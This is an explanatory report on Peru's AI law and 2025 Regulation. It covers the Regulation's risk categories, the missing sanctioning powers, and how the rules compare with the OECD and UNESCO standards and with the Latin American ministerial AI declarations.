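# Peru's AI governance in international context: OECD, UNESCO and Latin American peers

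## What AI rules does Peru have, and who enforces them?

Peru has had a law on artificial intelligence since July 2023 and a detailed regulation under it since September 2025. It has also accepted two international standards: the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Neither standard is legally binding on its own, so ministries and companies must follow them only as far as Peru's domestic rules require. Parts of those rules follow the standards' wording, and one article requires public bodies to promote the OECD's principles among their staff.

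### Law 31814 and the drafts of 2024

The statute, Law 31814, is short and mainly promotional. The prime minister's office restated its purpose in the preamble to the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025) as promoting the use of AI within the country's digital transformation to foster economic and social development, with priority for people and human rights. The law sets out six principles, including risk-based safety standards and ethical development for responsible AI. It also declares the development and use of AI a matter of national interest and requires an annual report to Congress, as the trade magazine Mercado Negro noted in *Gobierno publica ley que fomenta uso de inteligencia artificial*.

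The authority under Article 4 of Law 31814 is the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (PCM), the prime minister's office, which acts through its Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (SGTD). The SGTD must direct, evaluate and supervise both the use of AI and the promotion of its development, so the same officials promote and oversee the technology. The law left most of the remaining detail to a regulation that the executive had to write.

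That took more than two years. The government published a first draft for comment in May 2024. The draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2024), began with an ambitious object, which was to establish conditions that guarantee respect for human rights and the safe, ethical and transparent use of AI. A second consultation ran through an online form from 25 November to 6 December 2024. In the final version, the object in Article 1 is only to lay down rules under the law, and the language on human rights is in Article 2, among the aims. The move makes little difference because the duties come later in the text.

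President Dina Boluarte signed the 36-article Regulation on 8 September 2025 as Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, and the official gazette published it the next day. The decree requires the bodies concerned to pay for everything, including the SGTD's work as supervisor, out of their existing budgets, with no extra money from the Treasury.

The Regulation covers public bodies, state-owned companies, and the private firms, civil-society groups, universities and citizens that belong to what Peruvian law calls the National Digital Transformation System. It exempts personal use, as well as defence and national security uses that respect several of its principles, such as non-discrimination and accountability. Most duties fall on the "developer", who designs, programs or trains an AI system, and the "implementer", who integrates or deploys it. If a hospital buys a triage tool, the company that trained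 the model is the developer and the hospital is the implementer.

### Three levels of risk

What the Regulation classifies is the use of a system, so the same software can be lawful in one place and banned in another. A prohibited use (the Spanish term is *uso indebido*, improper use) is one that affects fundamental rights or well-being in an irreversible, significant and negative way. Article 23 of the Regulation gives six kinds:

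- influencing people's decisions by deception or manipulation, for instance with subliminal techniques or by exploiting their emotional or economic vulnerability;
- autonomous lethal capability in the civilian sphere;
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or that affects fundamental rights disproportionately;
- inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data, and scoring people in ways that produce discriminatory or disproportionate results;
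- real-time biometric identification to categorise people in public spaces;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or from personality traits.

The ban on biometric identification has a wide exception for the police, covering preliminary investigations of a long list of serious crimes, including murder, kidnapping, human trafficking, extortion, money laundering, illegal mining and offences against the public administration. Article 23 does not require a judge's authorisation for this use. It also permits systems that help a human assess whether a person took part in a crime, if they rely on objective, verifiable facts about existing criminal activity and if people can supervise and audit them.

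High-risk uses of AI are lawful under conditions. Article 24 classes AI as high-risk if it manages critical national assets such as energy, water, telecommunications and banking, or guides medical screening, diagnosis or prognosis. The article also covers decisions about children's admission and assessment at school, hiring, dismissal and working conditions, access to social programmes and health services, and credit, though not the detection of financial fraud. Inferring people's emotions at work or in school is high-risk too, although the official text places this at the end of the item on health. The last category is any other use that endangers life, safety or fundamental rights and is either very likely to stigmatise or discriminate or very hard for a human to supervise.

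Everything else counts as "acceptable risk", which the Peruvian digital-rights group Hiperderecho called a residual category in *IA en el Peru Reglamento listo datos pendientes* (2025). In practice, the developer or implementer makes the first classification. Either may ask the SGTD whether a use is prohibited or high-risk, but neither has to, and there is no public register where high-risk systems must be listed.

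### What the rules require

For high-risk uses, Article 25 of the Regulation requires the developer or implementer to tell users beforehand, in clear and simple terms, what the system is for, what it mainly does and what kind of decisions it can make. They can do this with a visible label, but don't have to. If a system makes decisions that affect human rights, the people affected must also get an explanation of the result and the main criteria and factors behind it, in language they can understand. Trade secrets limit how much a company has to disclose.

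The Regulation places heavier duties on public bodies. Under Article 28, each one must approve an institutional AI policy that contains at least the Regulation's principles. When it develops AI systems, it must use the Peruvian version of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It must also publish the source code of publicly funded AI systems under a free or open licence. In high-risk uses that could significantly affect health, education, justice, finance or access to basic services, it must keep humans involved in the decision. Those people need enough training not to be swayed by the system's output, and they must be able to stop, correct or overrule it. Article 29 also requires security audits before the system goes live and for as long as it runs.

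Private developers and implementers have the same duty of human oversight under Article 31. They must also adopt policies on security, privacy, transparency and accountability, and make their employees aware of AI risks. For a high-risk system, they must keep an up-to-date record of how it works, where its data came from, the logic of its algorithm and its expected social and ethical effects.

The rules for public bodies and companies differ on the impact assessment, which examines, before a system is built or deployed, how it could harm people's rights and how to prevent that. Article 30 requires public bodies to carry one out for every high-risk system, while Article 32 lets companies do so "voluntarily". A company that does one must document its findings and keep the records for at least three years in case a court or agency asks for them. In return, the SGTD "promotes" awards for companies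 that take part. Companies may still have little reason to volunteer, since an assessment creates evidence that an authority might later demand, and a competitor that skips it breaks no rule.

Article 32 makes the impact assessment voluntary for companies, but they may not have noticed. *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a client alert from the Lima law firm Osterling, lists the assessment among private-sector obligations and does not mention that it is voluntary. This may be sensible as cautious advice, but it misstates Article 32.

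Article 30 of the Regulation is in the chapter on public bodies, but it requires "the developer or implementer" to correct the risks that an assessment finds. A private supplier that builds a benefits-screening system for a ministry could therefore end up doing much of the work of a compulsory assessment. The Regulation does not specify how the ministry and the supplier would divide this work.

### Who can punish a breach

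Most of the SGTD's powers concern rules and information. Article 8 of the Regulation lets it issue guidelines and standards and give binding opinions on how to interpret AI rules. It must also supervise compliance, and when it finds a breach, it informs "the competent authorities" so that they can act. Article 35 lets it request information from developers and implementers and send them recommendations or technical alerts.

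The SGTD then refers the case to other authorities. If a public body fails to apply the Regulation, the SGTD reports the failure to the Comptroller General, the state's audit authority, which can pursue the officials responsible. If it learns of a possible violation of intellectual property, data protection or other fundamental rights, Article 34 requires it to notify whichever authority can investigate and sanction. Citizens can send alerts through a government web page. Anyone who feels harmed by an AI system can also go directly to Indecopi (the agency for competition and intellectual property, which also handles consumer complaints), the national data protection authority or the police cybercrime division.

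The Regulation does not list offences, set a scale of fines or authorise the SGTD to impose fines. Under Peru's general law on administrative procedure, Law 27444, only a norm with the rank of a law can give an agency power to impose sanctions. The Regulation could not grant this power because it is a supreme decree, which ranks lower, and Law 31814 did not grant it either.

Articles 34 to 36 do not provide for fines or the suspension of a company's AI operations. However, *IA y regulación en Perú* (Aynosa, 2026), a column in the financial daily Gestión, appeared with a caption warning companies of both "economic fines" and suspension, with an immediate halt where there is a risk of irreversible harm. The closest provision is an internal design requirement that a company's own staff be able to stop a high-risk system. It does not give any official the power to order a stop.

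Companies can still be fined for misusing personal data. Article 26 confirms that anyone who breaks data protection rules while using AI is liable under the Data Protection Law, Law 29733, which has its own penalties. For example, if a bank scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model and processes their data unlawfully, the data protection authority can fine it, as it could before the Regulation existed. If the bank handles the data properly but keeps no record of the model's logic, it breaches Article 31. The SGTD can then ask questions, send a recommendation and look for another authority whose law covers the omission, though it may not find one.

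Indecopi, one of the bodies to which Peruvians can take complaints about AI, has used AI in some of its own investigations. Rosales Diaz (2026), in *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores*, reported that specialists disagree over whether current law allows this in proceedings that can end in a sanction. A report from the prime minister's office had reopened the argument.

### The timetable, and what has happened since September 2026

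The Regulation entered into force on 22 January 2026, ninety working days after publication. The bans in Article 23 and the SGTD's supervisory powers applied from that day. The transparency duties and the specific obligations of public bodies and companies take effect in stages.

| Due by | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2026 | Executive, legislature, judiciary, autonomous constitutional bodies | Uses in health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
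| 10 September 2027 | Social health insurance, regional governments, public universities, state companies | Uses in transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
| 10 September 2028 | Municipalities of Types A, B and C | Uses in production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| 10 September 2029 | None | All other uses |

Municipalities of Types D to G can decide whether to apply these duties, according to their resources. The separate rows for small firms and microenterprises give a small private clinic a year longer to comply than a large hospital chain. But read literally, they also require a small company whose use of AI falls under "all other uses" to comply in 2027, two years before a large company doing the same thing, which the drafters may not have intended.

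Montezuma (2026), in *Tablero digital 2026*, called 10 September the first compulsory deadline for the five private sectors, and Morales Cáceres (2026), in *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA*, expected it to draw companies' data protection officers further into decisions about AI. The SGTD's head, Ricardo Cristopher Zapata De La Rosa, focused instead on AI as a pillar of productivity and competitiveness in *Perú avanza para consolidarse como un referente regional en transformación digital* (2026), a video that the state news agency, Andina, recorded on the eve of the deadline. Two days before the deadline, the prime minister and the US ambassador signed a three-year memorandum on AI cooperation, which the SGTD will coordinate on the Peruvian side, according to Gestión's *Estados Unidos y Perú acuerdan cooperación en IA* (2026). This gives some idea of what else a small budget has to cover,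 though it doesn't prove that supervision is weak.

The pension office, ONP, adopted an AI policy in 2026 that applies to all its staff and covers bias, transparency and human oversight, according to a database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes. In a resolution the same year, the tax authority, SUNAT, cited the Article 28 duty to adopt such a policy. The government also approved the National AI Strategy 2026–2030 that the Regulation called for.

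The SGTD had 180 working days after the Regulation was published, until around the beginning of June 2026, to approve ethical guidelines for the development and use of AI. It does not appear to have published them by early December. The Regulation also calls for SGTD guidelines on algorithmic transparency, supplementary rules on impact assessments and a protocol for citizens' alerts, but sets no deadline for them, and they do not appear to have been published either. If they do not exist, ministries have had to assess high-risk systems since September with little guidance beyond the three paragraphs of Article 30.

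The gap may matter less than it seems to, because much of the AI that Peruvian public bodies openly describe is modest. The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies lists several examples under *Ley N. 31814, Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial*: a virtual assistant that answers taxpayers' questions, a tool that extracts data from road-maintenance documents, and software that helps planners name their indicators. Few of these look like high-risk uses, though systems that rank households for social programmes or patients for treatment would.

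### Attempts to change the law

In February 2026 David Jiménez Heredia, a Fuerza Popular member of Congress, proposed a bill to close the enforcement gap. He argued in *Proyecto de ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza* that without explicit, enforceable obligations, neither the authorities nor the people affected could check whether AI systems meet the standards. The bill would require impact assessments for all high-risk systems, including private ones, and create a mandatory national register of these systems, most of it public. People would have the right to know when AI had contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, and to have a competent human review the decision. Developers, providers and operators would be liable for damage if they had skipped the assessment or neglected oversight.

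The bill would also insert a new Article 6 into Law 31814, which would subject any breach of the law or the Regulation to inspection and sanction "under the applicable sectoral administrative regimes". This would supply the statutory basis for sanctions that is now missing, but the bill sets no fines and does not make the SGTD responsible for imposing penalties. The bank with no record of its model would face a penalty only if banking rules provided for one. Like the Regulation, the bill provides no new funding.

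Congress does not appear to have voted on the bill, and its present status is unclear. A two-chamber parliament has since replaced the single-chamber Congress that received it. Another bill from the same period, 13553/2025-CR, would amend Article 4 of Law 31814 to make implementation "progressive and collaborative" across the country. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (2026) sent Congress a report on this second bill in February, but the bill does not appear to have become law either.

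In August 2026, Peru briefly had a possible faster way to create sanctions for AI. The new government of President Keiko Fujimori, the leader of Fuerza Popular, sent parliament a 66-item request for temporary power to legislate by decree, according to Saldarriaga Valverde (2026), in *Gobierno presentó proyecto de delegación de facultades legislativas*. Montezuma noted that the request included cybersecurity and digital governance. A legislative decree has the rank of a law, so the government might have been able to write the sanctions without waiting for an ordinary bill if parliament had worded the powers over digital governance broadly enough.

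Parliament granted much less in Law 32743, published on 22 October 2026, which lets the government legislate for 90 days only on citizen security and the El Niño weather phenomenon. *Publican ley que delega facultades al Ejecutivo por 90 días* (Bugarin, 2026) describes measures ranging from prisons, firearms and the phone lines that extortionists use to emergency aid and housing, none of which concerns AI regulation. The powers lapse around 20 January 2027, and a general power to fine companies for breaking the Regulation would have to come from an ordinary law.

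## What did Peru accept at the OECD and UNESCO, and what reached its law?

The OECD and UNESCO AI standards are recommendations, so they cannot supply the missing power to fine. They have mattered to Peru mainly because its drafters could borrow their wording. The OECD's standards also matter because Peru wants to join the organisation, and existing members decide whether to admit it.

### The OECD AI Principles

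Peru signed up to the OECD's AI Principles in Paris on 22 May 2019, along with the OECD's 36 members at the time and five other non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Romania. The OECD (2019) called the principles the first set of intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) formally sets them out.

A state that formally accepts an OECD recommendation is called an "adherent", whether or not it is a member. Adherents make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to put the recommendation into practice. The AI Principles are not one of the OECD's Decisions, which legally bind its members, so a Peruvian who thinks a ministry is ignoring the Principles has no legal case on that ground alone.

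The five principles are addressed to everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI, as well as to governments:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities.
- **The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** This principle also covers human oversight.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
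- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions.
- **Accountability.** Those responsible should be able to trace data and decisions, and should manage risks at every phase of a system's life.

Five further recommendations are only for governments, which should invest in AI research; foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing and tools; shape rules that encourage innovation and are compatible with other countries' rules; build skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and cooperate internationally.

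The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI, implicit objectives and systems that keep changing after deployment. In May 2024 it revised the principles to address misinformation, misuse outside a system's intended purpose and environmental sustainability, and called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also put more emphasis on making national AI rules compatible, because there were many more of them by then.

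The OECD's follow-up on the Recommendation is light. Its Digital Policy Committee must report on implementation by May 2029, five years after the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. The committee's 2024 report concluded in general terms that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. If this were Peru's only link to the OECD, the government could go years without having to explain a specific gap in implementation.

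### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, where every member state has a vote, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021 for all 193 members at once, so Peru did not have to sign anything to accept it. The Recommendation's content is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, requires governments to submit any recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. UNESCO collects these reports every four years but has no penalty for reports that lack substance.

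The UNESCO text is longer and more specific than the OECD's. It has ten principles and eleven policy areas, including health, gender, culture and the environment. It opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and the OECD text has no equivalent provision. Peru's bans on both are narrower, because they apply only under certain conditions.

UNESCO also asks governments to set up a procedure for ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities. Peru's compulsory assessment for public bodies fits that request fairly well. The voluntary assessment for companies is harder to reconcile with the OECD's accountability principle, under which everyone in the chain should manage risk systematically.

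UNESCO offers a readiness assessment to find out how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. A national team works through a questionnaire on five subjects: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. The team combines statistics with descriptive answers and consults officials, companies, academics and civil-society groups. The result is a report with recommendations for the country, without a pass mark or a ranking.

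UNESCO does not appear to have published a readiness report on Peru as of early December 2026, and it is unclear whether it has started one. A report would have been most useful before September 2025, while the government could still easily change the Regulation.

### Where the wording matches

The clearest borrowing is in Article 6(j) of the Regulation, which defines an AI system almost clause by clause as the OECD does.

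| Element | OECD wording | Article 6(j), translated |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Purpose | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "objectives in explicit or implicit form" |
| Operation | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations or decision-making" |
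| Effect | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or digital environments" |
| Variation | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | "autonomy and the capacity for understanding and adaptation after deployment" |

Peru's definition includes "content" and adaptation after deployment, both of which the OECD added in November 2023. The drafters therefore used the revised definition, or a text that had copied it, not the one Peru accepted in 2019.

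Their one substantive addition is "understanding", which the OECD does not attribute to AI systems. It probably changes little, because the sentence only describes a way in which systems vary. A company could still argue that a simple scoring model lacks understanding and so falls outside the Regulation, though the first sentence of the definition would count against that argument.

The principles are a looser match. Article 7 adds ten to those in Law 31814.

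| Article 7 | In the OECD's principles | In UNESCO's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Part of the human rights principle | Own heading |
| Privacy of personal data | Part of the human rights principle | Own heading |
| Fundamental rights | Part of the human rights principle | A founding value |
| Copyright | A risk to manage, under accountability | No heading |
| Security, proportionality and reliability | Own heading, without proportionality | Two headings |
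| Awareness and education | Only in the advice to governments | Own heading |
| Sustainability | Part of the growth principle | Own heading |
| Human oversight | Part of the human rights principle | Own heading |
| Transparency | Own heading | Own heading |
| Accountability | Own heading | Own heading |

Judging by headings alone, UNESCO's list is closer to Peru's than the OECD's is, because only UNESCO's has headings for awareness, human oversight and proportionality. Peru added copyright as a separate principle.

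The text under the headings is more mixed. UNESCO's proportionality principle concerns whether AI is an appropriate means to a legitimate aim. Article 7 requires only that safeguards be proportionate to the risk, and the rest of that item follows the OECD's safety principle, including the phrase "other adverse conditions". A ministry could satisfy Peru's version without considering whether it needed an AI system.

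Article 7's wording on sustainability, however, is the best textual sign that the drafters consulted UNESCO's document. It calls for an assessment of human, social, economic, cultural and environmental effects, in line with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. UNESCO's principle lists the same five kinds of effect and refers to the same goals, while the OECD's has no such list.

Some of the OECD's advice to governments also has a counterpart in the Regulation. Article 17 provides for a controlled testing environment in which the authorities can relax rules for AI systems, and Article 13 covers AI skills from school to university. Article 25 gives people affected by a high-risk system an explanation, but does not require the information they would need to challenge the result. The Regulation also does not provide the support that the OECD recommends for workers displaced by AI.

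### How strong is the evidence of influence?

Matching wording does not show where the wording came from. The definition, for example, appears in almost the same two sentences in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Peru helped to negotiate, so a Peruvian official could have taken it from either document.

The evidence of OECD influence goes beyond resemblance, because Article 28.9 of the Regulation requires public bodies to promote their staff's compliance with the OECD's international recommendations and ethical principles on AI. An official who disregards these principles does not breach Article 28.9, which only requires public bodies to promote them. But the drafters clearly knew the OECD's work and wanted civil servants to follow it. The decree never names UNESCO.

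The Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital (SGTD) also credited the OECD directly. In 2025, while the Regulation was still unfinished, its slides on Peru's accession, *Recomendaciones Comité de Política Digital (DPC)*, listed Law 31814 and the work on the Regulation among the "strategic results" of aligning with the organisation. The statement deserves weight because the SGTD is in charge of the Regulation. However, officials would be expected to credit the OECD in a presentation about progress towards joining it, and the same list covers most of Peru's digital policy, including the Digital Government Law and the SGTD itself.

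The prime minister's office published an explanatory memorandum with the first draft in May 2024. If it explains the choice of definition or principles, it would be direct evidence of the drafters' sources, but whether it credits the OECD or UNESCO for particular articles remains an open question. For now, OECD influence on the Regulation is well supported, while UNESCO influence is likely but inferred from similar wording.

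### Why the OECD has more leverage

Peru applied to join the OECD in 2012, and in January 2022 the organisation invited it to open accession talks. The OECD (2022) first asked Peru to confirm its adherence to two general statements of OECD values and aims, and then drew up a roadmap. The technical phase began in June 2023, when Peru submitted an assessment of its laws and practices against more than 240 OECD legal instruments.

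Twenty-three OECD committees review Peru, and each must give a favourable opinion before the 38 current members decide by consensus whether to admit it. Ana María Sánchez, the ambassador who leads Peru's bid, gave Congress a progress report on 27 January 2026, recorded in the Congreso de la República's *8.ª Sesión Extraordinaria* (2026). Twenty committees had evaluated Peru by then, but only six had finished with a favourable result. Eleven had sent letters with priority recommendations, which Peru must answer with action plans and, in some cases, changes to its rules. The Digital Policy Committee was one of the eleven, and the SGTD coordinates the response.

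Sánchez told the legislators that OECD recommendations are not obligatory. Ernesto Bustamante, who chaired the session, agreed that membership would not force Peru to change anything, but said the country has to produce certain laws during accession. An OECD committee cannot order Peru to amend the Regulation, but it can withhold its approval until Peru does. UNESCO has no comparable approval to withhold. The OECD's pressure ends once a country joins, because it no longer needs the committees' favourable opinions.

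It is less clear how much of this pressure concerns AI. According to the Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital, the Digital Policy Committee stressed the need for strategies on AI, digital security and data governance, and for work on cryptography and digital identity. The slides then list the action Peru has taken on each of eleven OECD instruments. These instruments cover subjects such as broadband, children online, health data, spam and encryption, but the AI Recommendation is not among them.

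The committee may have been broadly satisfied with Peru's AI rules, or the SGTD may have reported on them elsewhere. Either way, the committee's known request was for a strategy, and nothing in the slides suggests that it also asked for fines, a register of high-risk systems or compulsory assessments for companies.

### The National AI Strategy

The government approved that strategy, the ENIA 2026–2030, by ministerial resolution and published it on 1 May 2026. It also had a domestic reason to act, since the Regulation had set a deadline of September 2026.

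The ENIA applies to all public bodies, while companies, universities and citizens may use it as a reference, according to Andina's *Peru* (2026). Each public body must appoint an AI officer and then write an action plan covering at least three years, with a diagnosis, objectives, indicators and priority projects. The officer coordinates the work and oversees ethical and quality standards. The state will also share data, models and tools through an AI Peru Catalogue, which is close to what the OECD recommends for AI ecosystems.

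This does answer a request for a strategy, and the indicators should make it easier for the committee to check progress. Its weakness, which the Regulation shares, is that public bodies must align their plans with the ENIA only as far as their budgets and capacities allow. The prime minister's office had 90 working days, until around mid-September 2026, to approve guidelines on the AI officers' profile and functions. It is unclear whether it approved them.

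Four weeks after the ENIA appeared, Deputy Foreign Minister Félix Denegri told ambassadors from OECD countries that Peru was entering "a new stage" of accession, with greater demands and deeper reforms. He listed strategies for digital transformation and new technologies among the country's advances. At the same meeting, Sánchez named digital transformation, environmental policy and public governance among the remaining challenges (Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores, *Perú a la OCDE*, 2026). The statements are compatible because Peru had written its strategy but had barely begun to carry it out.

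By 25 June 2026 Peru had completed a first round before all 23 committees, and seven had concluded their reviews, according to the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores' *Perú en la OCDE* (2026). Agriculture was the latest of the seven, which did not include digital policy. The ministry said the technical phase was close to 40 per cent complete.

The government that took office in the summer still aims to join the OECD. Foreign Minister Carlos Espá called further steps towards accession a priority for 2027 (Gestión, *Carlos Espá rechaza “falsa dicotomía” entre Estados Unidos y China*, 2026), and the cabinet reviewed the process in early November (Correo, *Consejo de Ministros revisó normas sobre seguridad penitenciaria y proceso de adhesión*, 2026). Peru was still a candidate that month. Merino (2026) pointed out in *La oportunidad del Perú para avanzar hacia la OCDE* that the committees have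 to judge whether Peru has both approved the required reforms and put them into practice.

Bustamante told the January session that the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, had expected Peru to be a full member in 2027. That looks optimistic, since sixteen committee reviews were still open in June. Colombia and Costa Rica took about five years from the invitation to the last committee's approval, and Peru will reach the five-year mark in January 2027. The delay has one advantage for anyone who wants stronger AI rules, because the Digital Policy Committee will probably still be reviewing Peru while public bodies write their first action plans.

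### Ties with the Council of Europe and the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, invited Peru in 2023 to help negotiate its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, the convention is a treaty and would oblige Peru to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. As of early December 2026, Peru does not appear to have signed it. The three-year memorandum with the United States is about developing AI, according to Gestión. It will expire in September 2029, when the last of the Regulation's duties for companies take effect.

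## What has Peru agreed with other Latin American governments?

Latin American and Caribbean ministers adopted four declarations on AI between 2023 and 2026, and Peru joined at least the first two. All four draw on the UNESCO Recommendation and mostly concern what governments will study, discuss and share. They are non-binding, so they give Peruvian ministries and companies no new legal duties.

### Santiago and Cartagena

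Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, convened the first summit in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. The declaration has no list of countries, but Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) named Peru among the 20 that signed.

In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), governments agreed to take the UNESCO Recommendation and its assessment tools into account when writing AI policies, and to start analysing whether they needed new laws. Peru had little left to do on the second point, because it had enacted Law 31814, which called for a regulation, three months earlier. The governments also supported training, investment, shared computing capacity and monitoring of AI's effects on workers, but set no amounts or dates.

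In a paragraph covering both public bodies and private companies, the ministers described due diligence and assessments of harm as a minimum ethical framework, in line with each country's own laws. Peru did not go as far two years later, when its Regulation made impact assessments voluntary for companies. The reference to national laws leaves room for that choice, but the choice is hard to reconcile with a minimum framework.

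The ministers took some of the language in the Santiago text from a Montevideo Declaration on AI that a group of researchers had issued on 10 March 2023. Footnotes credit the researchers' declaration for two passages, one of which says that Latin Americans should take part in research and development and not merely supply raw data and low-value annotation. The ministers adopted their own, separate Declaration of Montevideo 19 months after the researchers issued theirs.

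Colombia had earlier hosted a summit in Cartagena, on 8 and 9 August 2024. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) names Peru among its 17 participating countries. They agreed to share good practice on AI in schools and public services, and on building advanced models in Spanish and Portuguese. They also promised to work towards coordinated positions in international talks on AI. The UN's Global Digital Compact was due for adoption the following month. The ministers looked to the working group from Santiago and to the next summit, in Montevideo, and the Cartagena summit does not appear to have created a body or roadmap of its own.

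### The Montevideo roadmap

Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, organised the Montevideo summit with UNESCO and CAF on 3 and 4 October 2024. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), ministers approved the region's first AI roadmap, which has five areas:

- rules for AI and the institutions that oversee it;
- skills and changes in the job market;
- safeguards for vulnerable people;
- the environment and the climate;
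- infrastructure.

Each area has its own planned products and activities. The ministers described the roadmap as guidelines for national policies and a way to strengthen regional dialogue, and they stressed each country's power to set policy according to its own interests. They also wanted every country in the region to carry out UNESCO's readiness assessment so that the results could be combined into a regional diagnosis.

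It is unclear whether Peru took part. The declaration refers only to "the countries gathered", and Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reports that 20 countries chose the Dominican Republic as the next host but does not name them. Peru probably attended, since it had been in Cartagena eight weeks earlier.

The roadmap covered 2024 and 2025. When ministers met again in 2026, they credited it with progress on "regional instruments" for AI governance, according to the OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The summary does not name the instruments, so the claim is hard to check. In Montevideo, the ministers had also agreed to hold the summit every year, but there was none in 2025 and the next one came 20 months later.

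The readiness assessments have moved faster. A 2026 index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, counted eight countries in the region, including Peru, that published theirs between April 2025 and the index's closing date. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a joint position by 30 civil-society and academic organisations, reports this count. Peru's inclusion is doubtful because UNESCO does not appear to have published a Peruvian report. Peru may have completed an assessment that is hard to find, or the index may have counted an earlier stage of the work.

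### What became of the regional council

The most ambitious decision in Santiago was to set up a working group "with a view to" creating an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile was to lead the group and call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Every country promised to appoint a contact person.

Governments seem to have kept the preparatory group but shelved the council it was supposed to prepare. A year later, the Declaration of Montevideo thanked Chile, handed the lead to Uruguay and asked the group to write its own terms of reference and coordinate the roadmap, but it did not mention a council. In Santo Domingo, the ministers made the group a permanent body that monitors the roadmap and updates its outputs. The OECD's summary of that decision does not mention a council either.

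A council might have had its own members, rules and budget, but the working group relies on UNESCO and CAF, which serve as its technical secretariat and have offered technical and financial help. If either withdrew its support, the governments would have to find other staff and money to keep the group going.

Peru does not appear to have held a post in the group. Its known commitment is to appoint a focal point, as every country agreed to do in Santiago. It is unclear who has led the group since June 2026, when Uruguay may have passed the role to the Dominican Republic.

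### The 2026–2027 roadmap

The ministers met for the third summit in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. UNESCO, CAF and the Dominican government's technology office convened it, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries took part, but neither it nor the OECD's summary lists them, so Peru's participation is again unconfirmed.

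The new roadmap keeps the five areas from Montevideo and gives governments 12 months to carry it out. Its planned outputs are more specific than anything in the earlier declarations:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI;
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents;
- an open online course on taking gender into account in AI policy;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
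- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and on "data sandboxes", controlled settings for trying out uses of data.

The disinformation group is meant to bring together technical specialists, academics and international organisations to monitor false content and develop tools against it. But Luciana Benotti, a language model specialist at Argentina's National University of Córdoba, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in a generative model's output. A playbook could help an electoral authority decide whom to call and what to publish when a fake recording spreads, even if no software can reliably identify it as fake.

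The data standard could be the most useful item for Peru, because the ENIA already plans for public bodies to share data and models through a common catalogue. A regional standard would make it easier to use Peruvian data alongside data from neighbouring countries. None of the planned outputs would require Peru to amend the Regulation.

### Are the declarations useful?

Supporters argue that small and middle-sized countries have more influence together. Aisén Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, said in Santiago that it would be historic for Latin America to go to the UN's talks on AI governance as a bloc, because the region had not taken part in them before. CAF's president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, also wanted the region to act as a bloc in defining AI policy, Radio Nuevo Mundo reported. This is a sensible aim for Peru, which can do little on its own to influence a UN text.

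Shared work can also make up for a lack of specialists. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that countries often adopt technology faster than their institutions can learn to regulate it. A regional course or playbook would save each government from having to write its own. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) presented Santo Domingo as a step beyond the earlier summits because governments had agreed on concrete priorities.

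Globethics' joint position counts the ministerial roadmap among the region's strengths but describes regional coordination as "still incipient". It asks for binding international instruments, long-term funding, independent audits and regular progress reports. It addresses these requests to governments and international organisations ahead of a UN meeting in Geneva and is not a point-by-point criticism of the declarations, but much of what it requests is missing from the regional process. Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic, told SciDev.Net that regional agreements are fundamental, but that this one leaves out "sovereignty", by which he meant making use of knowledge produced in and for the region.

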